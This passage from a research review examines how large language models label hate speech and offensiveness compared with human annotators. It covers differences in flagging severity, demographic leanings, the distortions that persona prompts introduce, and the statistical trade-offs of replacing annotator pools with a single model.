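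Sachdeva and Boudol kept the post scores and item difficulties from human ratings and estimated only the models' severities and step thresholds. The table shows the models' severities for the reference comments. The last column uses these severities to compare each model's odds of giving a more hateful answer with those of a rater whose severity is zero.

| Model | Severity | Odds multiplied by |
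|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.03 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.56 |

All nine models had a lower severity than the median human annotator, meaning they flagged posts more readily. The models differed widely, and GPT-5.4's severity was closer to zero than to the severities of most other models. Severity also varied among people, and Kennedy and colleagues measured this variation with a reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. A model below the human median can therefore still resemble many individual annotators.

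Exposure to this corpus in training is unlikely to explain the gap. The models may have seen parts of it, since it is freely available with its labels, but that would probably have made their answers more like people's.

### Severity and capability

More capable models tended to flag less readily. Sachdeva and Boudol had 33 models rate the reference comments and compared the models' severities with their scores on a general capability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The correlation was 0.52, so capability accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity.

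Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that this may be because developers changed their alignment training over time, more of the recent models reason before they answer, or capable models make finer judgments. The data can't separate these explanations, because newer models are usually also more capable. Many of the 33 models also come from the same few developers, including eight from Anthropic, so they provide less evidence than 33 unrelated models would.

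The trend has clear exceptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.4 on the index (51.5 against 47.9) but flags content more readily, so a platform can't infer a model's flagging threshold from its general ability.

### A broad reading of "hate speech" and a literal reading of "genocide"

A single severity score can hide opposite tendencies in a model or a person, so Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated an adjustment for each model on each question. Of these 90 adjustments, 30 were statistically significant. All nine models flagged more readily on the hate speech question than their overall severity predicted, but they generally flagged less readily than predicted on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

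Two comments illustrate how models applied some labels less often than people did. In one, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people labeled it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of models. The other described violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models labeled it a call for violence, but 75% of people also labeled it a call for genocide, compared with 11% of models.

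The models' answers follow the wording of the questions more closely than the workers' answers do. The dehumanization question gives the example of comparing people to an animal, and the genocide question asks about the deliberate killing of a large group. Some workers may have used these questions to express how strongly they condemned the comment. If the task is to apply a written rule, the models' literal reading may be better, even though it differs from the workers' answers.

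Models also agreed with each other on the hate speech question much more than they agreed with people. The table shows this for six of the ten questions. The first two columns of figures use Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for many raters. The last column uses a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Question | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Models' agreement with the median person |
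|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Dehumanization | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Models agreed with the median person less on hate speech than on any of the other nine questions, but their agreement with each other was nearly at its highest there. This would happen if the models leaned the same way. Part of the contrast could come from the hate speech question having three answer options while the others had five.

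Sachdeva and Boudol think that the models label a comment as hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a targeted group, and suspect that safety training causes this. The models may instead be reading every question literally. The prompt defines hate speech broadly and genocide narrowly, so a literal reading would produce many "yes" answers for hate speech and few for genocide. This would fit Casanova and colleagues' finding that models flag too much under broad definitions and too little under narrow ones. Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving the same models a narrower definition of hate speech. If safety training is responsible, much of the extra flagging should remain.

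People and models both had trouble using the five answer options for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide. On a well-functioning scale, each step toward "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than the step before. The models' step thresholds for these questions did not follow this order, which means that the models did not use the middle answers consistently. These questions had already been reduced to two answers in the corpus because people did not use the five options well either.

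### The target and the order of the questions

Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether a model's threshold changes with the group that a comment targets. They estimated an adjustment to each model's severity for each of the 14 groups covered by the 5,990 comments. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant.

All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the models' overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to flag less readily than predicted and the less capable ones more readily. Llama 3.3 and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive overall to which group a comment was about.

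These effects could come from training data, developers' policies or the human baseline. Because the post scores come from human ratings, a bias in those ratings would look like the opposite bias in the models. Giorgi and colleagues report that only 56 of about 8,000 annotators in the reduced corpus were Muslim. If the other annotators missed some anti-Muslim insults, a model that caught them would appear too sensitive.

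The order of the questions also affected the models' ratings. The original prompt moved from sentiment toward genocide, and Sachdeva and Boudol wrote a second one that put genocide first. Most models then rated the posts as less hateful. The change was significant for Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3, the four least capable models. Perhaps an insult seems milder after a question about mass killing. The new prompt also dropped one question's example of comparing people to an animal, but that probably explains little of a shift across all ten questions.

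With the new question order, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% probability to 35%. Its severity rose from −0.76 to about −0.15, slightly more than if it had been replaced with GPT-5.4 under the original order.

Asking each question in a separate prompt had less effect on most models, changing their severities by at most 0.18. But MiniMax M2.5 flagged posts much more readily, and its severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03. The study had no human ratings with the questions in reverse order or asked separately, so it can't show whether these changes affect people less than models.

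### Which differences a cutoff can correct

The differences in severity that Sachdeva and Boudol measured are differences in threshold, which are the easiest kind to correct. If a model gives scores, a platform can require a higher score before it removes a post. This works only if the model puts posts in roughly the right order, and these models did. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' ratings alone, it ranked the 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

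A higher cutoff would reduce the extra hate speech flags, but on the question about dehumanization, it would make the models miss even more of what people flag. It would not resolve the differences in how models interpret the questions, so the platform would have to rewrite them or decide that it wants the literal interpretation. A single cutoff also can't correct the differences between targets, because models flag comments about some groups more often than people do and comments about other groups less often.

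Giorgi and colleagues found that when a group of people leans one way, a persona with the same attribute does not reliably lean the same way. A platform that replaced its annotators with such personas would lose most of the differences between groups. It would also introduce some new ones, since 29 of the 65 persona biases were in combinations where people showed no significant difference. The method cannot detect a threshold that all of a model's personas share. If Solar had flagged twice as many comments as people did under every persona, its personas would still have agreed with each other.

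## Whose judgments does a model reproduce?

When people disagree about a post, a model's label matches only some of their judgments. If it usually matches the same group's, a platform that labels with the model adopts that group's judgment, whether or not anyone chose it. Researchers have tested whether models without an assigned persona favor particular groups' judgments, and whether assigning a persona can correct this.

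### One gap that recurs across datasets

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* that early results contradicted each other. Sun and colleagues found that models agreed most with white people and women on the POPQUORN dataset. Schäfer and colleagues used the same dataset and also found that models leaned toward white people, but not toward women. Santy and colleagues used another dataset and found that models agreed most with Asian Americans.

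Alipour and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar label five datasets, which together hold about 219,000 labels from people of known gender and ethnicity. The prompts repeated the questions that the people had answered and mentioned no identity. For each group, the researchers averaged the members' labels on every post and correlated the model's labels with those averages. These are some of the results for GPT-4o mini:

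| Dataset | Black annotators | White annotators | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

All three models' labels matched those of white annotators more closely than those of Black annotators in all five datasets. No other gap was consistent across datasets. The models matched women more closely than men in four datasets and less closely in the fifth. Three of the datasets include Hispanic annotators, whom the models matched more closely than white annotators in one and less closely in two.

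The researchers then asked what predicts whether a model gives the same label as a particular annotator, which happened about 60% of the time. Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together predicted very little (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the overall rate). The figure rose to 0.213 when they added:

- the post's difficulty, measured by how much its annotators disagreed;
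- the annotator's sensitivity, meaning how high their label ranked among all the labels for that post;
- how close the annotator's label was to the average of their own gender and ethnic group;
- the label itself, because a model that calls many posts offensive will tend to match people who do the same.

If a model has a 60% chance of matching an annotator, then by these estimates the chance falls to about 21% when the post is two standard deviations harder, and rises to about 71% when the annotator is two standard deviations more sensitive. This could explain the contradictory results. A group can look close to the model because its members happened to get easier posts, or because a few sensitive annotators supplied many of its labels, and both of these vary by chance between datasets.

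The gap between Black and white annotators remained after these adjustments, but it was small for a single label. If a model has a 60% chance of matching a white annotator's label, it has about a 57% chance of matching a comparable Black annotator's label.

### Difficulty and demographics

Brown, Atreja and colleagues drew a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B label comments for toxicity or offensiveness and emails for politeness, with three different prompts for each task. They measured disagreement among the human annotators of each text as normalized entropy:

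$$H = -\frac{\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}{\log n}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of annotators who chose label $x$, and $n$ is the number of labels. For a yes-or-no question, $H$ is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly.

This disagreement was a far better predictor of whether a model matched an annotator than gender, race or education. The demographic effects also changed direction between datasets. The models matched white annotators more often than others on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, but less often on NLPositionality. The probability of agreeing with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 would mean favoring neither group. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label with a model need not worry much about underrepresenting particular groups.

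Disagreement among annotators strongly predicts how often a model's labels match theirs, partly because of arithmetic. If ten people split five to five on a yes-or-no question, any label will match exactly half of them, whichever model gives it. Difficulty can therefore account for most of the variation in matches without affecting which group a model favors. When Brown and colleagues left entropy out of their analysis, the demographic results hardly changed, so controlling for difficulty had neither masked a larger gap between groups nor accounted for the small ones.

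The two studies differ less in their numbers than in their conclusions. Brown and colleagues' range appears to consist of regression coefficients converted to probabilities. If so, the gap that Alipour and colleagues found for Black annotators would be about 0.47 on the same scale, well within that range. It remains disputed whether the gap recurs and whether a gap of this size matters.

Brown and colleagues' analysis could easily have missed the gap because it grouped all non-white annotators together. In NLPositionality, GPT-4o mini agreed with Asian annotators almost as closely as with white ones (0.65 and 0.66), but much less closely with Black annotators (0.41). Asian annotators are nearly three times as common in that dataset as Black annotators, so an average over all non-white annotators would largely reflect the people the model matched well. Brown and colleagues also asked the models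 whether the dataset's posts were toxic, whereas the annotators had answered a narrower question about hate speech.

### A test with too few people

In both studies, different people labeled different posts, so a group could have labeled an unusual set of posts. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) avoided this by using a dataset in which all 112 raters judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The raters said whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe, for example because it was harmful or biased. They belonged to ten groups, such as Black women and Asian men.

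GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average rating at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. To test whether the model was closer to some groups than others, Movva and colleagues shuffled the raters' race and gender labels 5,000 times and recalculated the correlations to see what random groups of the same size would produce. For a group the size of the Latina women, the random correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. The actual correlation fell within that range, and those for the other nine groups fell within theirs.

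With about 11 people in each group, the test could not have detected gaps of 0.05 or 0.08, the sizes Alipour and colleagues found in two of their datasets, so this result does not mean that GPT-4 treated the groups alike. Raters' correlations with GPT-4 varied about as much within groups (standard deviations of 0.075 to 0.132) as across the whole pool (0.107). Knowing a rater's race and gender would therefore help little in predicting how well GPT-4 matched their ratings.

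GPT-4 also disagreed with the raters as a whole. It labeled as unsafe 21 conversations that most raters considered safe, usually because the chatbot had repeated a stereotype that the raters did not mind or had failed to object to a hateful remark. It was more lenient than most raters on another 27 conversations, mostly ones where the chatbot gave harmless-looking advice on topics such as health or money. Some of a model's leanings may therefore not match those of any particular group of people.

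### Why measures disagree

Correlating a model's labels with a group's can give the opposite answer to counting how many labels match. Suppose a group rates three posts 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect because it ignores the consistent difference in severity, but none of the labels match. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model represents the group perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure.

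Correlations with a group's average also depend on how many of its members rated each post. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two members' ratings, the average of $k$ members' ratings correlates with the view they share at:

$$r_k = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Suppose a model perfectly reproduces both the shared view of Black annotators and the shared view of white annotators, and $\rho$ is 0.5 in both groups. If each post has one Black rater and five white raters, the model's correlation will be 0.71 with the Black average and 0.91 with the white average. The gap arises entirely because one person's rating is noisier than an average of five.

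Real datasets are lopsided in this way. Of the POPQUORN annotators in Alipour and colleagues' analysis, 79% were white and 13% were Black, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.42 probably overstates the model's lean. Their comparison of single labels does not have this problem, which may partly explain its smaller gap.

### Comparing whole distributions

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 models with the full spread of each group's ratings instead of its average. The models have downloadable weights and between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. The human ratings come from a dataset that Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Beyond Demographics*, in which 971 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails or the intimacy of tweets on a five-point scale. Each text received about six ratings.

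The researchers gave each model the same question and five options, from A to E. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option, not only its top answer, so that they could compare this distribution with that of a group's ratings.

In one of the Reddit comments, the commenter swears, hopes for the end of certain laws, and wants old men to "stop trying to tell women what they can and can't do with their bodies". Four men and four women rated how offensive the comment was. The table shows their ratings and the probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B. In the means, A counts as 0 and E as 1.

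| | A (not at all) | B | C | D | E (very) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0.375 |
| Llama, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.05 |

Men and women have the same mean, so anyone who compared averages would see no difference between them. But the men all chose the middle of the scale, while the women ranged from one end to the other. The similarity score in the study captures this. It uses the earth mover's distance, $D$, which is how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other:

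$$D = |P_1-Q_1| + |P_2-Q_2| + \dots + |P_{K-1}-Q_{K-1}|, \qquad s = 1-\frac{D}{K-1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options, and $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the cumulative shares of the two distributions that fall in the first $k$ options. Going up the scale from A, the men's cumulative shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the women's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The differences add up to 1, so the similarity $s$ is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Identical distributions score 1, and groups at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

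The male persona improved Llama's similarity to the men from 0.76 to 0.91. The female persona improved its similarity to the women only from 0.64 to 0.67, because it put 84% on "not offensive at all". The women were more divided, with half giving that answer and one of the four finding the comment very offensive. Four people are too few to represent a gender, so the example only illustrates the method.

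### The default lean

Across the three tasks combined, models without a persona were closest to white and college-educated annotators. Gender made almost no difference. Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

Models' ratings were more similar to white annotators' ratings than to Black annotators', by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The 0.047 gap is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability one step further from Black annotators' ratings.

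These sizes are not reliable, because the score depends partly on how many raters labeled each text. Suppose a model gives every option a probability of 20%, whatever the text says. It would score a perfect 1 against five raters who each chose a different option, but only between 0.5 and 0.7 against a single rater. Groups with more raters per text therefore look closer to any model that spreads its probability widely, as base models do.

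Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank a lot and a few reversed, so most of the gap measured in those models came from the number of raters. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but every one of these models remained closer to white than to Black annotators. Instruction training may therefore have narrowed the racial gap less than the fall from 0.089 to 0.047 suggests.

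The lean is also weaker on offensiveness, the task that most resembles moderation. On this task, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to white than to Black annotators, with an average gap of 0.023. The lean toward college graduates disappeared, and 9 of the 12 models were closest to people with a high school education or less. A platform concerned that its politeness labels reflect graduates' views may not have the same problem with its offensiveness labels.

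These findings support Alipour and colleagues' result about race, but they aren't independent evidence, because both studies used POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Brown and colleagues used the same ratings, and they count only 65 non-white people among the 262 annotators for that task. Anything unusual about those 65 people would affect all three analyses.

### Personas that overshoot

Personas made little difference to the instruction-tuned models on average. Five of the 12 came closer to the groups they were supposed to represent, two stayed the same and five moved further away. But the average combines gains for some groups with losses for others.

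Persona prompts reduced similarity to human annotators most on judgments of offensiveness. When a prompt told instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator, their similarity to real Black annotators fell by 0.074 compared with using no persona. The drop was 0.035 each for women and Asian annotators. It was 0.087 for Black women, the largest in the study, so a more specific persona reduced similarity further. Similarity to Black annotators also fell slightly on intimacy (by 0.018), while no minority persona reduced similarity on politeness.

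Occhipinti and colleagues then compared how much each group really differs from the average annotator with how much its persona changed the models' ratings. These are the results for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Black | White | Asian | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference from average | +0.052 | −0.018 | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.006 |
| Persona's effect, base models | +0.005 | −0.070 | −0.031 | −0.026 | −0.044 |
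| Persona's effect, instruction-tuned models | +0.080 | −0.026 | +0.010 | +0.039 | −0.004 |

Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than the average annotator did. A Black persona also raised instruction-tuned models' ratings, but by about 50% too much. Women's ratings were almost identical to everyone else's, yet a female persona still raised the models' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a persona elicits the stereotype that members of a group will take more offense, rather than the group's actual judgments.

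Even before a persona was added, the models must already have rated most comments as more offensive than Black annotators did. The overshoot alone does not explain the 0.074 loss in similarity for Black annotators, because moving 0.080 when the real difference is 0.052 is an error of only 0.028. But if a persona pushes nearly all ratings upward, a rise of 0.080 in the average can reduce similarity by at most 0.080, so a loss of 0.074 means that almost the whole movement was in the wrong direction.

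That fits the study's other results. Across models and personas, the more a persona raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more it reduced similarity (a correlation of −0.93). It also fits Sachdeva and Boudol's finding, on different data, that models flag content more readily than the median person does. Even if a group is more sensitive than average, a persona that reflects this can make the ratings worse, because the model's ratings are already too high for everyone. Correcting the model's ratings before adding a persona might make personas more useful, but the study did not test this.

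Without personas, the models rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Most personas raised the ratings, bringing them closer to the human ones. The Asian persona did so too, although Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average. Only 5 of 11 personas moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average. Like much of the failure on offensiveness, the apparent success on politeness therefore had little to do with the groups the personas represented.

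Safety training, rather than stereotypes, might also explain higher offensiveness ratings from Black and female personas. It might make a model more cautious whenever a prompt mentions a group that often faces abuse, even if the model has learned nothing in particular about what members of that group find offensive. One way to test this would be to mention the group without assigning it as an identity, for example by saying that a Black user reported the comment. If ratings rose as much as they do with a persona, caution would be the better explanation.

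### What the matched pairs show about training

Occhipinti and colleagues tested eleven of the models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so they could compare versions with the same pretraining. The instruction-tuned versions were closer to people overall, by 0.077 when no persona was used. The average effect of adding a persona was positive for every group in base models, but in instruction-tuned models it was positive only for white people, men, college graduates and people with a high school education, and negative for Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees.

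The base models' gains are not all signs of insight into the groups. These models rated comments as too offensive to begin with, and most personas lowered their ratings. Subtracting one persona's effect from another's removes any push that personas have in common, and so gives a fairer comparison:

| Difference in offensiveness ratings | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
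| Black minus white | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |

The base models' personas reproduced the racial difference almost exactly, and the instruction-tuned models' personas exaggerated it by half. Female personas from both types of model showed a sensitivity that the women in the data did not, and those from the instruction-tuned models showed more of it. This is better evidence for a stereotype than the raw effects, and it suggests that training after pretraining strengthened the stereotype.

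The comparison cannot show which part of alignment training is responsible. People with graduate degrees lost and people with only a high school education gained, so the losses do not divide neatly between majority and minority groups, although the paper's summary says they do.

The effect also depends on how the persona is worded. In a second version of the prompt, the model described itself in a short interview ("I am White") before it rated the text. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was negative for all 16 groups, including white people and men. The benefit to majority groups therefore disappeared, while the harm to Black annotators remained. Base models still improved for all 16 groups.

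### Do personas disagree the way groups do?

Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, asked whether personas reproduce the relations between groups. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where Giorgi and colleagues had found that personas' biases rarely matched people's. They dropped the "unclear" labels and compared five pairs of groups, such as men and women. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B.

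The first test measured agreement (kappa) between two groups' majority labels, and between the labels of the two corresponding personas. The last column shows the result when Llama predicted the other group's view, a task described below.

| Pair | People | Llama | Nemo | Qwen | Llama, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
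| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Nemo's personas disagreed with each other about as much as people did on every pair except politics, and Piot and Parapar suggest that Nemo may suit tasks where group differences matter. But personas can disagree as much as people do while disagreeing about different posts. When Piot and Parapar compared the personas' labels with people's, agreement was no better than chance. For example, the male persona had a kappa of −0.03 with the majority of women and the same kappa with the majority of all annotators.

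Personas may not be the only cause of this failure. Without a persona, Nemo agreed with people's majority labels at 0.53 to 0.71 on the posts that both groups in a pair had labeled. A fall to chance on the wider set of posts is steep for a model that can plainly recognize hate speech, so a fault in the prompting or the analysis could be responsible. Some of the sets were also small, with 96 comments for the political pair and 102 for sexuality.

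### A misleading measure of in-group sensitivity

Piot and Parapar's second test asked whether groups, and their personas, judge posts differently when the posts attack them. They calculated how well a group's labels agreed with everyone else's on posts about that group, and subtracted the agreement on all other posts:

$$\Delta = \kappa_{\text{targeted}} - \kappa_{\text{other}}$$

Piot and Parapar interpret a positive $\Delta$ as greater in-group sensitivity. Among people, $\Delta$ was +0.20 for Black annotators and +0.21 for gay annotators, but −0.16 for women and −0.21 for white annotators. Llama's Black and gay personas also had positive values (+0.08 and +0.33), so Piot and Parapar conclude that Llama partly reproduces the human pattern.

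However, $\Delta$ measures a change in agreement, not whether the group flags more. Suppose everyone else flags 40 of 100 posts about women. If women flag the same 40, kappa is 1. If women are more sensitive and flag those 40 plus 20 more, kappa falls to about 0.62, which lowers $\Delta$. The value for women could therefore reflect the greater sensitivity that the measure is supposed to detect, or lower sensitivity, since flagging fewer posts than others would also reduce agreement.

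The positive value for Black annotators is just as ambiguous. Sachdeva and colleagues showed by other means that Black annotators judge attacks on Black people more harshly. But Black annotators could also agree more with others on such posts because many contain slurs that everybody recognizes. Llama's values have matching signs, so its Black and gay personas agreed more with other annotators on the same kinds of posts as people did, but they did not necessarily judge those posts more harshly. A direct test would compare how often each persona and each group flags the same posts.

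### Predicting another group's view

In the third test, the model had to predict another group's reaction rather than give its persona's own. For example, it had to say, as a man, whether women would consider a comment hate speech. This helped Llama considerably, but Nemo and Qwen barely improved. Llama's kappa with the majority of Black annotators rose from 0.17 when it answered as a white person to 0.47 when it predicted Black people's reaction.

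Most of Llama's improvement in agreement with Black annotators reflected better agreement with annotators in general. The same change of prompt raised its agreement with the majority of all annotators from 0.15 to 0.43, nearly as large a gain. The results for men predicting women and women predicting men were similar, though somewhat more of the men's gain was specific to women. The simplest explanation is that the persona had made Llama's labels worse and the new question reversed that effect. Without any persona, Llama agreed with people's majority labels at 0.50 to 0.73 on the posts in the first test.

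Llama's predictions also made the groups too similar. The kappa between the labels it predicted for men and for women was 0.86, compared with 0.65 between real men and women. Piot and Parapar acknowledge that agreement above the human level may mean the model understates real differences.

A larger model and a more detailed persona had the same effect. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the male and female personas agreed at 0.90, and predicting the other group's view no longer helped. When the smaller Llama's prompt included a paragraph about a life spent hearing demeaning language, the two personas agreed at 0.94. Only the group's name differed between the male and female versions of that paragraph. It described a good reason to take offense but gave no information about how the two groups' reactions differ.

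### Can a persona supply a missing perspective?

A platform with no Black annotators could give a model the persona of one to add a perspective that its labels lack. For this to work, the model has to predict on which posts Black annotators would disagree with other annotators. Raising or lowering all ratings is not enough, because the platform could get the same result by changing its cutoff.

Movva and colleagues tested directly whether GPT-4 could predict how groups of raters differ. They described two groups to it, such as white and Black raters, and asked which had found a conversation less safe. Its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences for any of the three pairs of groups. This is a cleaner test than persona prompting because the model did not have to act as anyone, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

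Individual posts in Piot and Parapar's study show the same difficulty. Most women labeled a comment that compared a woman to a whale as hate speech and most men did not, but the male and female personas of each of the three models agreed with each other on it. Men and women agreed that a joke about the Ku Klux Klan hanging a Black man was hate speech, but each model's male and female personas disagreed. Llama's male persona flagged the joke and its female persona did not, while the other two models showed the reverse.

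A persona also tends to represent a group as if its members agreed. Instruction-tuned models usually put most of their probability on one or two options, whereas real groups are divided. Movva and colleagues found nearly as much variation within groups as among all raters, and the four women who rated the Reddit comment did not share a single view that a persona could reproduce. Even a persona that matched the group's average would leave out this disagreement, though an average may be enough for some purposes.

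More capable models might do better, since they may have learned more about where people differ, and none of these studies tested the strongest current models. However, among the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, size did not correlate with the benefit of a persona (0.02), although larger models generally matched human ratings better.

Information about the individual rater seems more promising than information about their group. Occhipinti and colleagues cite evidence that a rater's own past labels or stated values predict their judgments better than demographics do. This agrees with the earlier finding that demographics added nothing to a model that had already learned each annotator's habits. But to collect past labels, a platform would first need to recruit the people whose perspective it is missing.

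The case for personas is weak whether the default lean is small or large. If it is small, as Brown and colleagues conclude, a persona has little to correct, and they argue that the small gains in accuracy are probably not worth the risk of stereotyping. If the lean against Black annotators is large enough to matter, the persona meant to correct it has so far tended to make it worse in judgments of offensiveness, at least in instruction-tuned models, which platforms would use.

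## What changes when one model replaces many annotators?

When a platform replaces a pool of annotators with one model, it can no longer use averaging to cancel errors that differ from person to person. The model's errors hardly vary, and averaging can't remove errors that every label shares. A model can still be the better choice when the alternative is only a handful of people.

### Bias, variance and correlation

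Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat labeling as estimation. The quantity to estimate is a group's average judgment of a post, such as the share of women who would call it toxic. If $k$ annotators each give an estimate and the platform averages them, the expected squared error is:

$$\text{error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias, or how far the estimates are off on average. $V$ is the variance, or how widely individual estimates scatter, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between different annotators' deviations from their average.

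More labels reduce only the last term, leaving the shared error, which is the squared bias and $\gamma V$. In a varied pool of annotators, differences in background mostly add variance, which averaging reduces, but if the annotators have similar backgrounds, their shared leanings become bias. A model's leanings from training affect all of its answers, so they are bias too.

In an invented example, people have a bias of 0.10, a variance of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.1. A model has a bias of 0.15, a variance of 0.005 and a correlation of 0.9 between its repeated answers.

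| Number of labels | Error, people | Error, model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0275 |
| 5 | 0.0352 | 0.0271 |
| 10 | 0.0271 | 0.0271 |
| 100 | 0.0198 | 0.0270 |

One model answer has a lower mean squared error (0.0275) than five people combined (0.0352), but a slightly higher one than ten (0.0271). The square root of this figure, the typical error, is about 32 percentage points for one person and 17 for one model answer. Using a hundred model answers instead of one barely reduces the error.

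The model's bias, more than the high correlation between its answers, limits how far repeated answers can reduce its error. Amin and colleagues suggest that a model's repeated answers may be almost uncorrelated. With a correlation of zero, 100 answers would reduce the model's error to about 0.0226, but no number of answers could bring it below 0.0225, the square of its bias.

Alignment training seems to reduce a model's variance but increase its bias. Amin and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B from before and after this training. The variance of the model's estimates fell from about 0.033 to 0.001, while its average bias rose from 0.009 to 0.098. A Mistral model changed in the same way. The aligned versions were still more accurate when they gave a single estimate, but they had little variance left for averaging to remove. The bias figures are averages over many comments,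 so overestimates on some can cancel underestimates on others.

### How many people is one model estimate worth?

To test a model's estimates, researchers need to know what a group really thinks. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* for 120 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 60 targeting women and 60 targeting men. At least 50 women and 50 men rated each comment, and the benchmark was the share of each group who chose "toxic" or "very toxic". A separate set of 258 people then estimated those shares.

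Amin and colleagues gave models the same estimation task. They also recruited 97 non-binary participants, but the benchmark for this group is weaker because it averages only 15 ratings per comment.

A single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's estimate for all three groups. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would find a comment toxic. The models were less biased, and some tended to overestimate the number. One model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels from women, who said whether they themselves found the comment toxic.

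That comparison favors the model somewhat, because a few yes-or-no labels give only a rough estimate of a percentage. Suppose 70% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's label counts as either 0% or 100%, so its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging three to five labels reduces this to between 0.07 and 0.042, a typical error of 20 to 26 percentage points. A model with errors of that size could easily estimate that fewer than half of women would call the comment toxic.

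Direct labels from a random sample of the group also have no bias, so their average keeps improving as the sample grows. The model's advantage therefore applies when each post has few labels. Many moderation datasets have only three to six per post.

### People's estimates of other groups

In a study by Amin and colleagues, people were less accurate when they estimated the views of a group they didn't belong to. The increase in error was greater when women estimated men's judgments than when men estimated women's. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the model they used for this comparison, had similar errors for both groups.

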